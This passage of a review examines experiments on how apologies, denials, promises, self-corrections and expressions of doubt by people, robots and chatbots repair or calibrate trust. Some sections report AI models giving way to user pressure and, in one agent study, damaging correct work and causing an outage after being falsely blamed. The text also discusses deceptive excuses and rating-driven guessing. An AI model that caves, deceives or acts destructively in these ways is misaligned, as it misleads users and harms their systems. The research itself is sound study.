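The effect of lying took longer to show. In the third round, people who had received false notes were as likely to pass their money as people who had received none. After that, the partner's good behaviour restored trust among the others but not among the people he had lied to, and a later promise did little to help. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, the deceived people's trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and a run of fair returns, though the game lasted only seven rounds.

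In the second round, people who got a false note were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money, even though their partner had broken the same promise in the first round.

All participants learned after every round what the partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money. In ordinary life, someone who stops lending to an unreliable friend doesn't find out whether he would have paid them back. So good behaviour alone will probably restore trust more slowly outside the laboratory than it did here. An honest promise is more useful in that case, because it can persuade people to give someone another chance.

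### When the attempt to put things right fails too

Customer service researchers call it a double deviation when a company fails a customer and then fails to fix the problem. In *Trust Recovery Following a Double Deviation*, Basso and Pizzutti asked 104 students to imagine arriving at three in the afternoon at a hotel they had used and finding their room unavailable until five. In half of the cases, they also imagined complaining to a clerk who said he could do nothing. Trust fell by 2.64 points on a 7-point scale after the delay alone and by 3.24 after the delay and the useless reply, so the second failure lowered trust further, but by less than the first.

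The manager then apologised or promised that it wouldn't happen again. This hardly helped after the delay alone. After the double failure, an apology raised trust by 1.54 points and a promise by 2.11, but trust stayed below its original level. Basso and Pizzutti conclude that both responses work better after a second failure. However, customers who had complained got a phone call from the manager a day after they left, while he spoke to the others at the front desk. The call may have seemed more considerate. In a second experiment, about a broken internet connection, every customer got a call. Trust again rose more after two failures, but it ended lower than after one (3.70 against 4.86 with an apology), so the larger gain partly reflects a lower starting point.

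In a further experiment, 132 retail workers and business people read about a double failure. Average trust was 4.55 after a promise, 4.11 after an apology, and 3.19 after an offer of half price on the next stay, which was about the same as with no repair (3.15).

The last experiment seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. In one version, a hotel lost a booking because a clerk didn't know the procedures. In the other, it gave the room to people without reservations to stay full. After an apology, trust was higher when the hotel had acted on purpose (4.45) than when the clerk was incompetent (3.33), but after a promise it was higher in the case of incompetence (5.17 versus 4.18).

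The contradiction is smaller than it looks. No hotel denied anything, so the experiment can't show whether denial would have worked better than apology. Before anyone apologised, the manager had also told the customer what had happened, so the apology revealed no new guilt, unlike the accounting applicant's. After the clerk's mistake, the customer mainly needed to hear that someone had fixed the booking procedure, which was in the promise but not the apology.

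### A response can work without being justified

Most of these experiments count a response as better if it leaves trust higher. By that standard, a guilty applicant accused of fraud does best to deny it, as long as no proof emerges. Her denial would sound like an innocent applicant's, and viewers who had only hearsay would give both the same integrity rating, about 4.39. After the board had ruled on applicants who denied the charge, viewers rated the innocent one at 5.30 and the guilty one at 2.72. If half of those who deny fraud are guilty, a rating of 4.39 for everyone is close to the average of those two figures (4.01), but it is too high for the guilty applicants and too low for the innocent ones. Denial therefore restores trust overall without helping listeners tell which applicants to trust.

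A guilty person may have an even better lie than denial, which is to apologise for an honest mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that the tax return was equally wrong in every version, and that real violations are often ambiguous enough to pass for either incompetence or dishonesty. An applicant who had cheated on purpose could say that she hadn't known the rule and was very sorry. If viewers believed her, they might rate her integrity at about 5.32, compared with 4.39 if she denied everything and 2.73 if she confessed. She would look less competent, but people forgive that more easily. The experiments didn't test this lie, but it would be the natural one for a company that had designed its assistant to give the freelancer a flattering tax estimate. The assistant could apologise for misreading a table.

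Fuoli and colleagues say that nobody should read their results as advice, and that companies should never lie to the public. Because people rated the integrity of someone who had lied about a fraud hardly lower than that of someone who had confessed to it, Kim and colleagues suggest that managers deliberately place more trust in people who confess or less in people who lie. Otherwise, a guilty person is worse off for confessing whenever there is a fair chance that nobody will find out.

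## Apologies and corrections by machines, once and repeatedly

When people apologize, they usually convey that they regret what happened and mean to avoid repeating it. A machine can produce the same words without any regret, and often without any change in how it works, so users might reasonably ignore them. They might also respond as they would to a person, since Kox and colleagues found that an explanation affected trust in much the same way whether it came from a soldier or a robot. Much of the evidence on what machines should say after a mistake comes from experiments with robots, many of them simulated on a screen.

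### Compared with saying nothing

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants in a 2025 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared an attempt to repair trust in a robot with no attempt. Hindi reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025) that apologies and explanations worked best, but that Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

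The no-repair groups matter because trust tends to recover once a machine performs well again, whatever it says. Suppose people rate their trust at 5.0 before a mistake and 3.0 just after it. The robot apologises, gets its next few tasks right, and the rating climbs to 4.2. If the rating climbs to 4.0 when the robot says nothing, the apology added only 0.2 of the 1.2 points regained. In the week-long quiz experiment in Vienna, people who were never told what had gone wrong regained about half of the lost trust after one good day. A no-repair group can also show that a response did harm, for example by drawing attention to a mistake that people would have missed.

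By a common rule of thumb, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, there is about a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person who heard an apology would trust the robot more than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If apologies did nothing, the chance would be 50%.

An effect this small could explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Reviewing the robot literature in *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert counted three experiments in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they made no difference and one in which they lowered it. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The 22 pooled experiments averaged 171 people each, counting all groups. Esterwood and Robert's own 2022 experiment had 20 people in each group,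 which gives about a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of that size.

What counts as an apology also differs between experiments. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts: an expression of regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The accounting applicant's apology included several of these, while many robots just say sorry. Averaging the results of such experiments therefore gives little indication of how well an apology with all six parts would work.

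### What carries over from people

Between people, an apology tends to work best after an honest mistake, while denial often works better after an alleged fraud. Apologies for mistakes seem to work for machines too. According to Webb and colleagues' summary of *I Don't Believe You*, the experiment with the promise-breaking robot, an apology helped when people blamed the loss of trust on a lack of competence.

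Denying an integrity violation carries over less well to machines. Denial made the same robot's opponents more likely to retaliate. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that it also made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, after both competence and integrity violations.

The strength of the evidence may matter more here than whether the offender is a person or a machine, because the robot's opponents had seen it break its promise. A user who has caught an assistant inventing a source has also seen the failure directly, so a denial will probably do little to restore trust.

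### Three mistakes in ten boxes

Someone who uses an assistant every day may hear the same apology dozens of times. In 2023, Esterwood and Robert tested whether a robot could repair trust after repeated mistakes. According to a University of Michigan news release, *Robot* (2023), 240 participants worked with a robot that followed each mistake with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of the four responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness.

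Two closely related experiments by the same researchers give results for each mistake. In both, participants stood at a desk in a virtual warehouse while a robot brought them ten boxes, and they checked each serial number against a screen. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong, so the robot was right 70% of the time. After each wrong box, it gave the same kind of response:

- Apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
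- Promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."
- Explanation: "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
- Denial: it had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong.

The explanation gives no cause for the mistake, and participants could see from the serial number that the denial was doubtful. Neither is a good test of what a real explanation or a credible denial could do.

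The 2022 experiment had 100 participants, 20 for each response and 20 whose robot stayed silent. Participants answered three questions about trust just before and just after each wrong box. This table compares the silent robot with one that made no mistakes, and gives the *p*-value for whether the fall in trust differed between responses, including silence.

| Mistake | Extra fall in trust with a silent robot | Difference between responses |
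|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 points | *p* = 0.063 |
| Second | 0.93 points | *p* = 0.30 |
| Third | 1.00 points | *p* = 0.77 |

Each mistake clearly lowered trust, but no response was reliably better than silence or than any other response. After the second mistake, promises worked better among people who liked the idea of working with robots. This pattern didn't appear after the first or third mistake, and the groups were so small that it may be due to chance. The analysis treated every rise in trust as no change, so it could show that a response had limited the loss of trust but not that it had left trust higher than before the mistake.

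*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports the larger experiment, which had 400 participants in five groups of 80. In four groups, the robot responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, a promise or silence. In the fifth, it made no mistakes. Trust fell 0.14 points less after the second mistake than after the first. The fall after the third mistake was also slightly smaller than after the first, but not significantly so. The effectiveness of the responses did not change significantly from one mistake to the next (*p* = 0.29), so the experiment gives no clear sign that apologies, denials or promises become less effective over three mistakes.

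Apologies preserved trust better among participants who, before the task, had rated the robot as more capable of feelings and sensations. For each extra point on that scale, trust held up 0.44 points better after an apology and 0.32 points better after a denial. The difference was 0.15 points when the robot stayed silent, which was not significant, and there was no difference when it made a promise. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who credit a robot with feelings find the robot more sincere. They also acknowledge the objection that designing robots to seem conscious would be deceptive.

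Both experiments measured trust by questionnaire. Neither analysed how carefully people inspected the boxes, which would have shown whether they kept relying on the robot.

### Is three a limit?

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites the experiment with 240 people as support for a "three strikes" limit to repair, but three is just the number of mistakes the researchers chose. To show a limit, they would have to find that trust recovers fully after two mistakes and fails to recover after a third, with the same amount of good work following each.

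Webb and colleagues point out that there may not have been enough time to repair trust before the next mistake. The running-total model from earlier shows how much this could matter. Take the user who starts with totals of 8 and 2 and counts a failure twice as heavily as a success. If the robot says nothing and gets the third, sixth and ninth boxes wrong, the user's trust changes like this:

| Wrong box | Trust just before | Trust just after |
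|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Sixth | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ninth | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The model contains no limit, yet trust is well below its starting level after the third mistake. The user would need to see 26 correct boxes in a row for trust to return to 0.83, but the warehouse task ended one box after that mistake. Each mistake also lowers trust by less than the one before, as the second mistake did in the experiment with 400 people.

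Other evidence suggests that the number of errors people tolerate varies with what researchers measure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to reassign tasks to a robot after only two errors, even though it had apologised. An assistant's users may give up after one serious error or put up with fifty trivial ones. The warehouse experiments can't be used to predict which, because every error in them was of the same kind, a wrong box. A robot that is wrong three times in ten also probably should not regain all the trust people first had in it.

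### Broken promises

A robot that promises to do better can still repeat its mistake. Thomas reports in *Robots who goof* that promises did better than apologies and denials on benevolence and integrity in an earlier warehouse study by Esterwood and Robert. But when Esterwood and Robert later reviewed the result, they credited promises with repairing only belief in the robot's benevolence, not in its ability or integrity. That makes sense, because a promise to pick the right box expresses good intentions without making the robot better at picking boxes.

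In the three-mistake experiments, the robot promised to get the right box next time, then brought two right boxes before another wrong one. By the ninth box, participants had heard the promise twice and seen the robot fail after it each time. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which broken promises reduced trust more than simpler repairs did.

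An assistant that says "I'll be more careful with dates from now on" takes the same risk, and its users can't easily tell what that promise covers. Some assistants keep notes between conversations and others don't, and even one that remembers the instruction may misread the next date. Admitting that the date was wrong would be less risky than promising to get every later one right.

### Showing that something has changed

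Users have better reason to trust a machine again if they can see that it has improved. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work on robots in which demonstrating improvement, called a "model update", raised trust above its initial level. Sen and Lee contrast this with apologies, denials, explanations and promises, none of which fully restored trustworthiness after repeated failures.

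Apologies seem to repair trust only partly, and the rest depends on performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot's apology strongly restored people's ratings of how it communicated, but only partly restored their belief in its competence. The paper recommends adding corrective action and evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a confidence score. An assistant that gave a wrong page reference could similarly quote the passage from the correct page so that the user could check it.

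Robots may benefit just from showing that they know they failed. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found that, over sequences of failures, people rated robots with partial or full awareness of their failures higher than robots with none. The difference was clearest when the robot had failed to grasp an object or had planned badly. Showing awareness gives people useful information if it means the robot will stop and ask for help next time, but a robot could also report every failure without improving.

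### A robot that delivers medicine

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) inferred trust mainly from what people did. In the experiment, 16 people each handled 60 deliveries in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, they chose whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves, and then counted medicines. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. After a failure, it gave one of four responses: a short explanation, a long explanation that also described a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient.

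The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low at any moment. The model infers the level from the person's choices and estimates how each event changes it:

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
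| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was the best way to keep trust. Once someone had lost trust, a long explanation was the best thing to say, but a successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore it.

A robot can regain trust by succeeding only if someone sends it, though. People with low trust sent the robot about half the time, so a given delivery had only about an 8% chance of restoring their trust through success (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21). When they steered it themselves, low trust never recovered. For these people, a message may help more by persuading them to send the robot again than by restoring trust directly.

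These estimates are rough. If everyone had sent the robot every time, there would have been about 240 failures, or 60 for each response, and the real number was lower. A couple of decisions could account for the difference between 0.10 and 0.04. Every robot responded after failing, so the experiment can't show that any response was better than none. Each delivery also used a robot with a new name, so nobody could see a particular robot break its promise.

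High trust was a disadvantage in this game. The robot earned 50 points when it succeeded and lost 100 when it failed, so sending it earned an average of only 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering by hand. The denials that kept people sending the robot therefore lowered their scores. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, because it would be deceptive.

### Other support for denial, and for compensation

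Denial also helped to repair trust in a maze game described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025). People helped a robot find its way, and the robot made mistakes at set points. Justifying the mistake and promising to do better helped too.

Romeo and colleagues measured trust through people's behaviour in the game and questionnaires afterwards, and the two measures conflicted on the effect of the robot's voice. People's behaviour showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the game's default robot voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. An apology might also affect behaviour and ratings in opposite directions, or earn warm ratings without making people more likely to follow the machine's next suggestion.

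*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) studied people working online with a robot that repeatedly let them down, either by performing badly or by doing something morally wrong. The robot then apologised, denied the fault, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again the most, and it also reduced discomfort. These results are ratings and stated intentions, so they don't show whether people would go back to the robot.

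This result differs from that of the hotel study described earlier, in which offering half price on the next stay left trust about the same as no repair did. A discount on a future stay is worth something only to a guest who is willing to come back, so compensation that makes up for the loss immediately may work differently. For an assistant, this could mean redoing an entire faulty spreadsheet without using any of the user's monthly allowance. A refund doesn't make the next spreadsheet more accurate, but it shows that whoever runs the assistant is prepared to pay for its errors, which is a sign of benevolence.

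### How a chatbot should word an apology

Chatbots can tailor an apology to the mistake, which the warehouse robots couldn't. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology: a rote "I'm sorry", an empathic apology focused on the harm and on regret, and an explanatory apology describing how the mistake happened.

The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked solving problems and working in teams. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it cited an article on mindfulness that didn't exist. In the third, it seemed to get the time of her reservation wrong, perhaps by mixing up time zones. Participants saw two apologies at a time, each followed by the same correction, and picked the apology they preferred.

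People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but in the conversation about careers they favoured empathic ones, which acknowledged how the suggestion might have felt. For the invented article, they had no clear preference, although they thought the mistake was serious.

A true explanation can help Alice. If the chatbot tells her it mixed up two time zones, she knows to check its other appointments. But chatbots' explanations of their own behavior can be false, and because people prefer explanations, developers have a reason to train chatbots to give them whether or not they are true.

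The experiment measured preferences between apologies rather than trust, and nobody relied on the chatbot. The chatbot never corrected the mistake without apologising, so the results can't show whether any apology is better than none. Alice also noticed every mistake herself and was satisfied with every correction, whereas real users miss many mistakes and a chatbot's second answer is sometimes wrong too.

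### When the chatbot corrects itself

Self-correction differs from the other responses because the user may not have known that anything was wrong. Sen and Lee tested it with 120 participants, who talked for about 15 minutes to a friendly chatbot called Drew. While discussing health, Drew falsely said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After some small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from another chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

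All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally well, but ratings of Drew on a 7-point scale differed:

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The advantage of about 0.8 points is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, far more than the small average effect in the robot experiments. But those experiments compared a repair with silence, while Sen and Lee compared a chatbot that admitted its mistake with one whose mistake somebody else exposed. Their reported statistics correspond to 102 people, not 120, so each group was small.

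Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty. Others thought Drew had made a mistake in good faith and was willing to check its own claims. One said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew." People who felt a stronger social connection with Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. That connection could equally make them more likely to believe Drew's next false statement.

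Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the mistake without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end and there was no group in which the mistake went uncorrected. Drew's rating of 5.59 might be as high as before the mistake, or a point lower. The comparison shows only that participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when a web page or Dr. Kerry did so. Part of that gap could be due to the extra conversation with Drew, since the other groups finished with a web page or a different chatbot.

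A group that received no correction would be particularly informative because most of its members would probably never have realised that Drew was wrong. They might have rated Drew 5.6 or higher. In that case, a developer who cared only about ratings would have no reason to make an assistant point out mistakes that users had missed, even though those users would go on believing the error about spinach.

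Drew made only one mistake. A single correction may look conscientious, but after several, users might see corrections as a sign of unreliability and wait for one before believing any first answer. Participants didn't have to decide whether to follow Drew's next piece of health advice, so the experiment can't show whether those who trusted Drew more would also have relied on it more.

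## Which responses restore trust that matches reliability

Most studies of trust repair count higher trust as success, which makes sense only when trust was too low beforehand. In the hospital delivery game, for example, denials preserved trust but lowered players' scores. Under an alternative standard, a response should raise trust only as far as it gives evidence that the assistant is reliable.

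### How far a response should move trust

Suppose assistants come in two kinds, reliable and unreliable, and a user who has just caught an error thinks there is a 60% chance that hers is reliable. How far the next message should move her depends on its likelihood ratio: how often a reliable assistant sends such a message after an error, divided by how often an unreliable one does. She multiplies her odds by this ratio:

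new odds = old odds × P(message | reliable) / P(message | unreliable)

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a user thinks there is a 60% chance her assistant is reliable. If reliable and unreliable assistants both apologise after 90% of their errors, an apology has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate. If a reliable assistant finds and properly fixes 50% of its own errors and an unreliable one 10%, a correct self-correction has a likelihood ratio of 5. It raises her odds that the assistant is reliable from 1.5 (0.60/0.40) to 7.5, a probability of 0.88.

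The lack of a correction is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so her estimate should fall to 0.45. About 34% of users in her position would see a correction and 66% would not, so the average estimate stays at 0.60. A response can help users tell good assistants from bad ones, but it can't justify more trust in all of them. An apology that raises trust in every assistant that uses it is an improvement only if users trusted those assistants too little before.

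The figure of 0.88 assumes that the user had already allowed for the error. A user who first hears of an error from the assistant's own correction learns both that it made a mistake and that it fixed it. Of the two earlier assistants, the one that is right 95% of the time makes and fixes an error in 2.5% of its answers (0.05 × 0.5), and the one that is right 80% of the time does so in 2% (0.20 × 0.1). The ratio of these rates is only 1.25, so a user's estimate of 0.60 that the assistant is the better one should rise to 0.65. If the worse assistant fixed 20% of its errors instead of 10%, the ratio would be 0.625 and the estimate should fall to 0.48.

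Whether a self-correction should raise or lower trust depends on how often unreliable assistants also correct themselves, which nobody seems to have measured. Without that measurement, it is hard to interpret a study by Bluvstein and colleagues, cited by Sen and Lee, in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. Those people may have judged the evidence well, or they may simply have found the corrections appealing.

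Apologies are weak evidence of reliability because a developer can train any assistant to apologize. A proper correction is stronger evidence because the assistant has to find the right answer first. But an unreliable assistant can also replace one wrong answer with another. If it does this after a further 30% of its errors, and the user can't tell these replacements from proper corrections, the ratio in the first example drops from 5 to 1.25 (50/40). A correction is therefore stronger evidence when the user can check it.

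The size of a change in trust matters as well as its direction. Chu and Huang tested this with language models that had to choose a contract for a partner. The cheapest policy was to keep the basic contract after a success and switch to a performance-based one after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed one after a failure. Both models chose less protection after a success than after a failure, but more than they needed in each case. An experiment on people that reports only whether trust rose or fell would miss the same mistake.

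### Isn't an apology just good manners?

One objection to this arithmetic is that people often apologize out of courtesy, as when they step on someone's foot, without predicting how they will behave in future. An assistant that got a date wrong and carried on without acknowledging it would seem rude, and a user who left in annoyance might lose a tool that is right 95% of the time. In the repeated money game, a promise persuaded people to trust a partner who had started to behave well, and they earned more as a result.

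The objection holds for people whose trust has dropped too low, but the same words also keep people using an assistant that is wrong a third of the time. Politeness also affects more than how pleasant a conversation feels. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, even though they could check the answers. This evidence is indirect, because warmth in general isn't the same as an apology, but it suggests that manners can make people less careful.

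A brief apology, such as "sorry, that date was wrong", seems harmless if the right date follows. Courtesy is a reason to apologize, but it doesn't justify counting the resulting trust as a success. Researchers can ask people separately whether the assistant was polite.

### Repair when trust is too low, dampening when it is too high

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) defines trust repair as behaviour meant to raise a partner's trust and trust dampening as behaviour meant to lower it. Under this theory, a robot should estimate how well it can do a task and how well its human partner thinks it can, then try to adjust the partner's trust when the two differ. Over months of working together, these adjustments should bring trust closer to the level the robot's ability justifies.

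They sort events by whether the robot saw the problem coming:

| | The robot lets its partner down | The robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| It expected to | It has already lowered expectations and can refer back to its warning | It has talked itself down for nothing, which may erode trust over time |
| It did not expect to | Repair matters most here | It need not do anything |

A robot can dampen trust by warning that it may do badly in the present conditions, saying that it isn't confident, listing what it can't do or asking for help. de Visser and colleagues also recommend dampening after a lucky guess, and after a mistake that nobody noticed. By that definition, an assistant that corrects its own unnoticed error is dampening trust, although Sen and Lee studied such corrections as repair. A user who had counted the answer as a success learns that it was a failure, and may well need to lower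 her opinion of the assistant.

The theory also includes "relationship equity", goodwill that builds up over good interactions and helps a relationship absorb later failures. When a robot earns this goodwill by working well, it acts much like a large starting total in the running-total model. But an assistant can also earn goodwill by being pleasant, which then leads its user to discount evidence they ought to take seriously.

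The paper offers a theory with testable propositions but reports no experiment. The theory would also be hard to apply, because an assistant would need to estimate when it is likely to be wrong and what its user believes. Earlier results showed that models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones only moderately well, so an assistant that dampened trust whenever its confidence was low would often do so for right answers. The paper's list of repair methods includes blaming somebody else and insisting that no error happened, so it is not a list of recommendations.

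### Saying "I'm not sure"

The dampening method with the best evidence is to start an answer with a few words of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In their experiment, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from an AI search engine that was wrong on four. Half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" for another. The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so the phrases appeared on both right and wrong answers.

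People who saw the AI express no doubt agreed with it 80.9% of the time, and 63.9% of their final answers were correct. In the group that saw it express doubt in the first person, agreement was lower, at 74.8%, and 72.8% of final answers were correct. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The next table splits the results by whether the AI was right.

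| What people saw | Correct final answers when the AI was right | Correct final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, "I'm not sure, but" | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, "It's not clear, but" | 83.1% | 48.0% |

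Since the doubts were random, they were no evidence about any particular answer. They helped because this AI was wrong half the time and people followed it far too often. Random doubts would be less useful with a more reliable assistant, and could even do harm. In the table, "I'm not sure, but" raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Those effects cancel out for an assistant that is right about 74% of the time (8.4/11.4). With one that is right 95% of the time, random doubts would lower people's accuracy by about 2.4 points. The split was exploratory and the estimates are rough, but the conclusion about random doubt doesn't depend on the exact figures. Doubts that came mostly with wrong answers could help much more.

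The first-person phrases also made people less inclined to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without them), though they rated it about as trustworthy. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". A company that measured only repeat use would see this as a loss.

How much people rely on an answer depends greatly on how confidently it is phrased. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". The most doubtful opening therefore worked almost like a refusal. By contrast, Kim, Liao and colleagues found that people still agreed with more than 70% of doubtful answers, perhaps because an explanation with links followed the doubt.

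More detailed displays of uncertainty haven't proved better than simple ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. None of these displays made people more accurate than a fourth group that saw no uncertainty information.

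Two of the displays had unwanted effects. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty (73.0% vs. 67.4%), and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. People who saw scores for each step were less likely to open the links (31.8% vs. 55.7%) or search the web (24.7% vs. 34.2%). They seem to have used the scores instead of checking, although the scores came from the same model that wrote the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show people what current methods produce, so they didn't select answers with good scores, and those methods are often overconfident.

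That overconfidence limits any scheme of this kind. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models rarely express doubt, including a 2023 study in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Confidence that never varies has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does an apology that follows every error, so neither helps users judge reliability. Microsoft's design guidance recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them with their own users.

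### Apologies for correct answers

An assistant can also apologise when it has done nothing wrong. For example, a user writes "I'm pretty sure it's B", and the assistant says she is right and thanks her for catching the mistake, although its first answer was correct. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates the rate at which a challenge moves a model from a correct answer to an incorrect one (regressive) from the rate at which it does the reverse (progressive).

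When a model apologises after being challenged, the user should judge the apology by how often the model backs down when it was wrong compared with when it was right. If the two rates are equal, "You're right, I apologise" gives her no evidence about who was right.

Current models rarely give way on plain facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer for three turns. On questions with a known answer, the one they pushed was always wrong. With reasoning off, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about settled facts, 6.4% for puzzles where a single clue refuted it, and 29.7% for puzzles where refuting it took at least four clues. Emotional pleas and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6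 Luna, reasoned at full length, they never gave way on the harder puzzles.

In many of these cases, the model gave way on a puzzle it couldn't solve. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could, about a tenfold difference. So an assistant that backs down on a hard problem probably doesn't know the answer. That doesn't mean the user's answer is right, and in these conversations it never was.

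A bare "Are you sure?" is also a poor check. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that offer no alternative make models abandon correct answers but don't make them fix wrong ones. A user who challenges every answer to see which ones the AI keeps may therefore end up with fewer correct answers than she started with. In the running-total model, she would also count each apology for a correct answer as a failure, which would lower her trust. Asking for a source she can open would be safer.

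The damage is greater when the assistant acts on the accusation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 14 recent models do or take over computing tasks, confirmed that the work was correct and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The models couldn't access the systems holding the facts that would have settled the matter. In one case, a manager blamed a security certificate setting for a fault. The agent correctly predicted that removing the setting would break the website's secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused the outage.

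The worst of the 14 models, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then damage the work, while stronger ones often damaged it after finding the evidence that supported it. Mao and colleagues say the agent should keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. An automatic check on the agent's actions cut the harm by 74%.

These experiments measured how assistants behave, not how users' trust changes. A user who gets an apology for a correct answer may think the assistant is more polite but less knowledgeable, and neither impression would have much to do with how reliable it is.

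### Promises without memory

After an error, "I'll remember that from now on" is an empty promise if the assistant keeps no notes between conversations, because a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model. The assistant may not be lying, because its training data include many people who said such things and could remember them.

If assistants with and without memory are equally likely to promise not to repeat a mistake, the promise is no evidence that an assistant will do better, although it may well raise trust until the mistake comes back. de Visser and colleagues list an apology with a promise to improve as a method of repair, but don't ask whether the machine can improve. Nobody seems to have measured how often current assistants make promises they can't keep, or how users react when they find out. The nearest evidence is from robots whose broken promises reduced trust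 more than simpler repairs did.

An honest reply to a user's correction would say what the assistant has done or how long the change will last, such as "I've saved a note to write dates with the day first" or "I'll do that for the rest of this conversation, but I won't remember it in the next one." Users can check both claims. A developer could allow the first reply only when the system has saved a note, which would make the reply good evidence that the note exists.

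### What training on user ratings rewards

People usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right, so their ratings don't measure reliability, and training on them won't necessarily make assistants more trustworthy.

Training an assistant to get the highest satisfaction ratings could strongly favour guessing over refusing. In Nahar and colleagues' study, people who saw two refusals with reasons rated true answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, false answers 2.99 and refusals 1.91. If the assistant had a probability *q* of answering a question correctly, a guess would get an average rating of 3.77*q* + 2.99(1 − *q*). That is more than 1.91 even when *q* is zero, so the assistant would get the highest ratings by never refusing, even when it was sure to be wrong.

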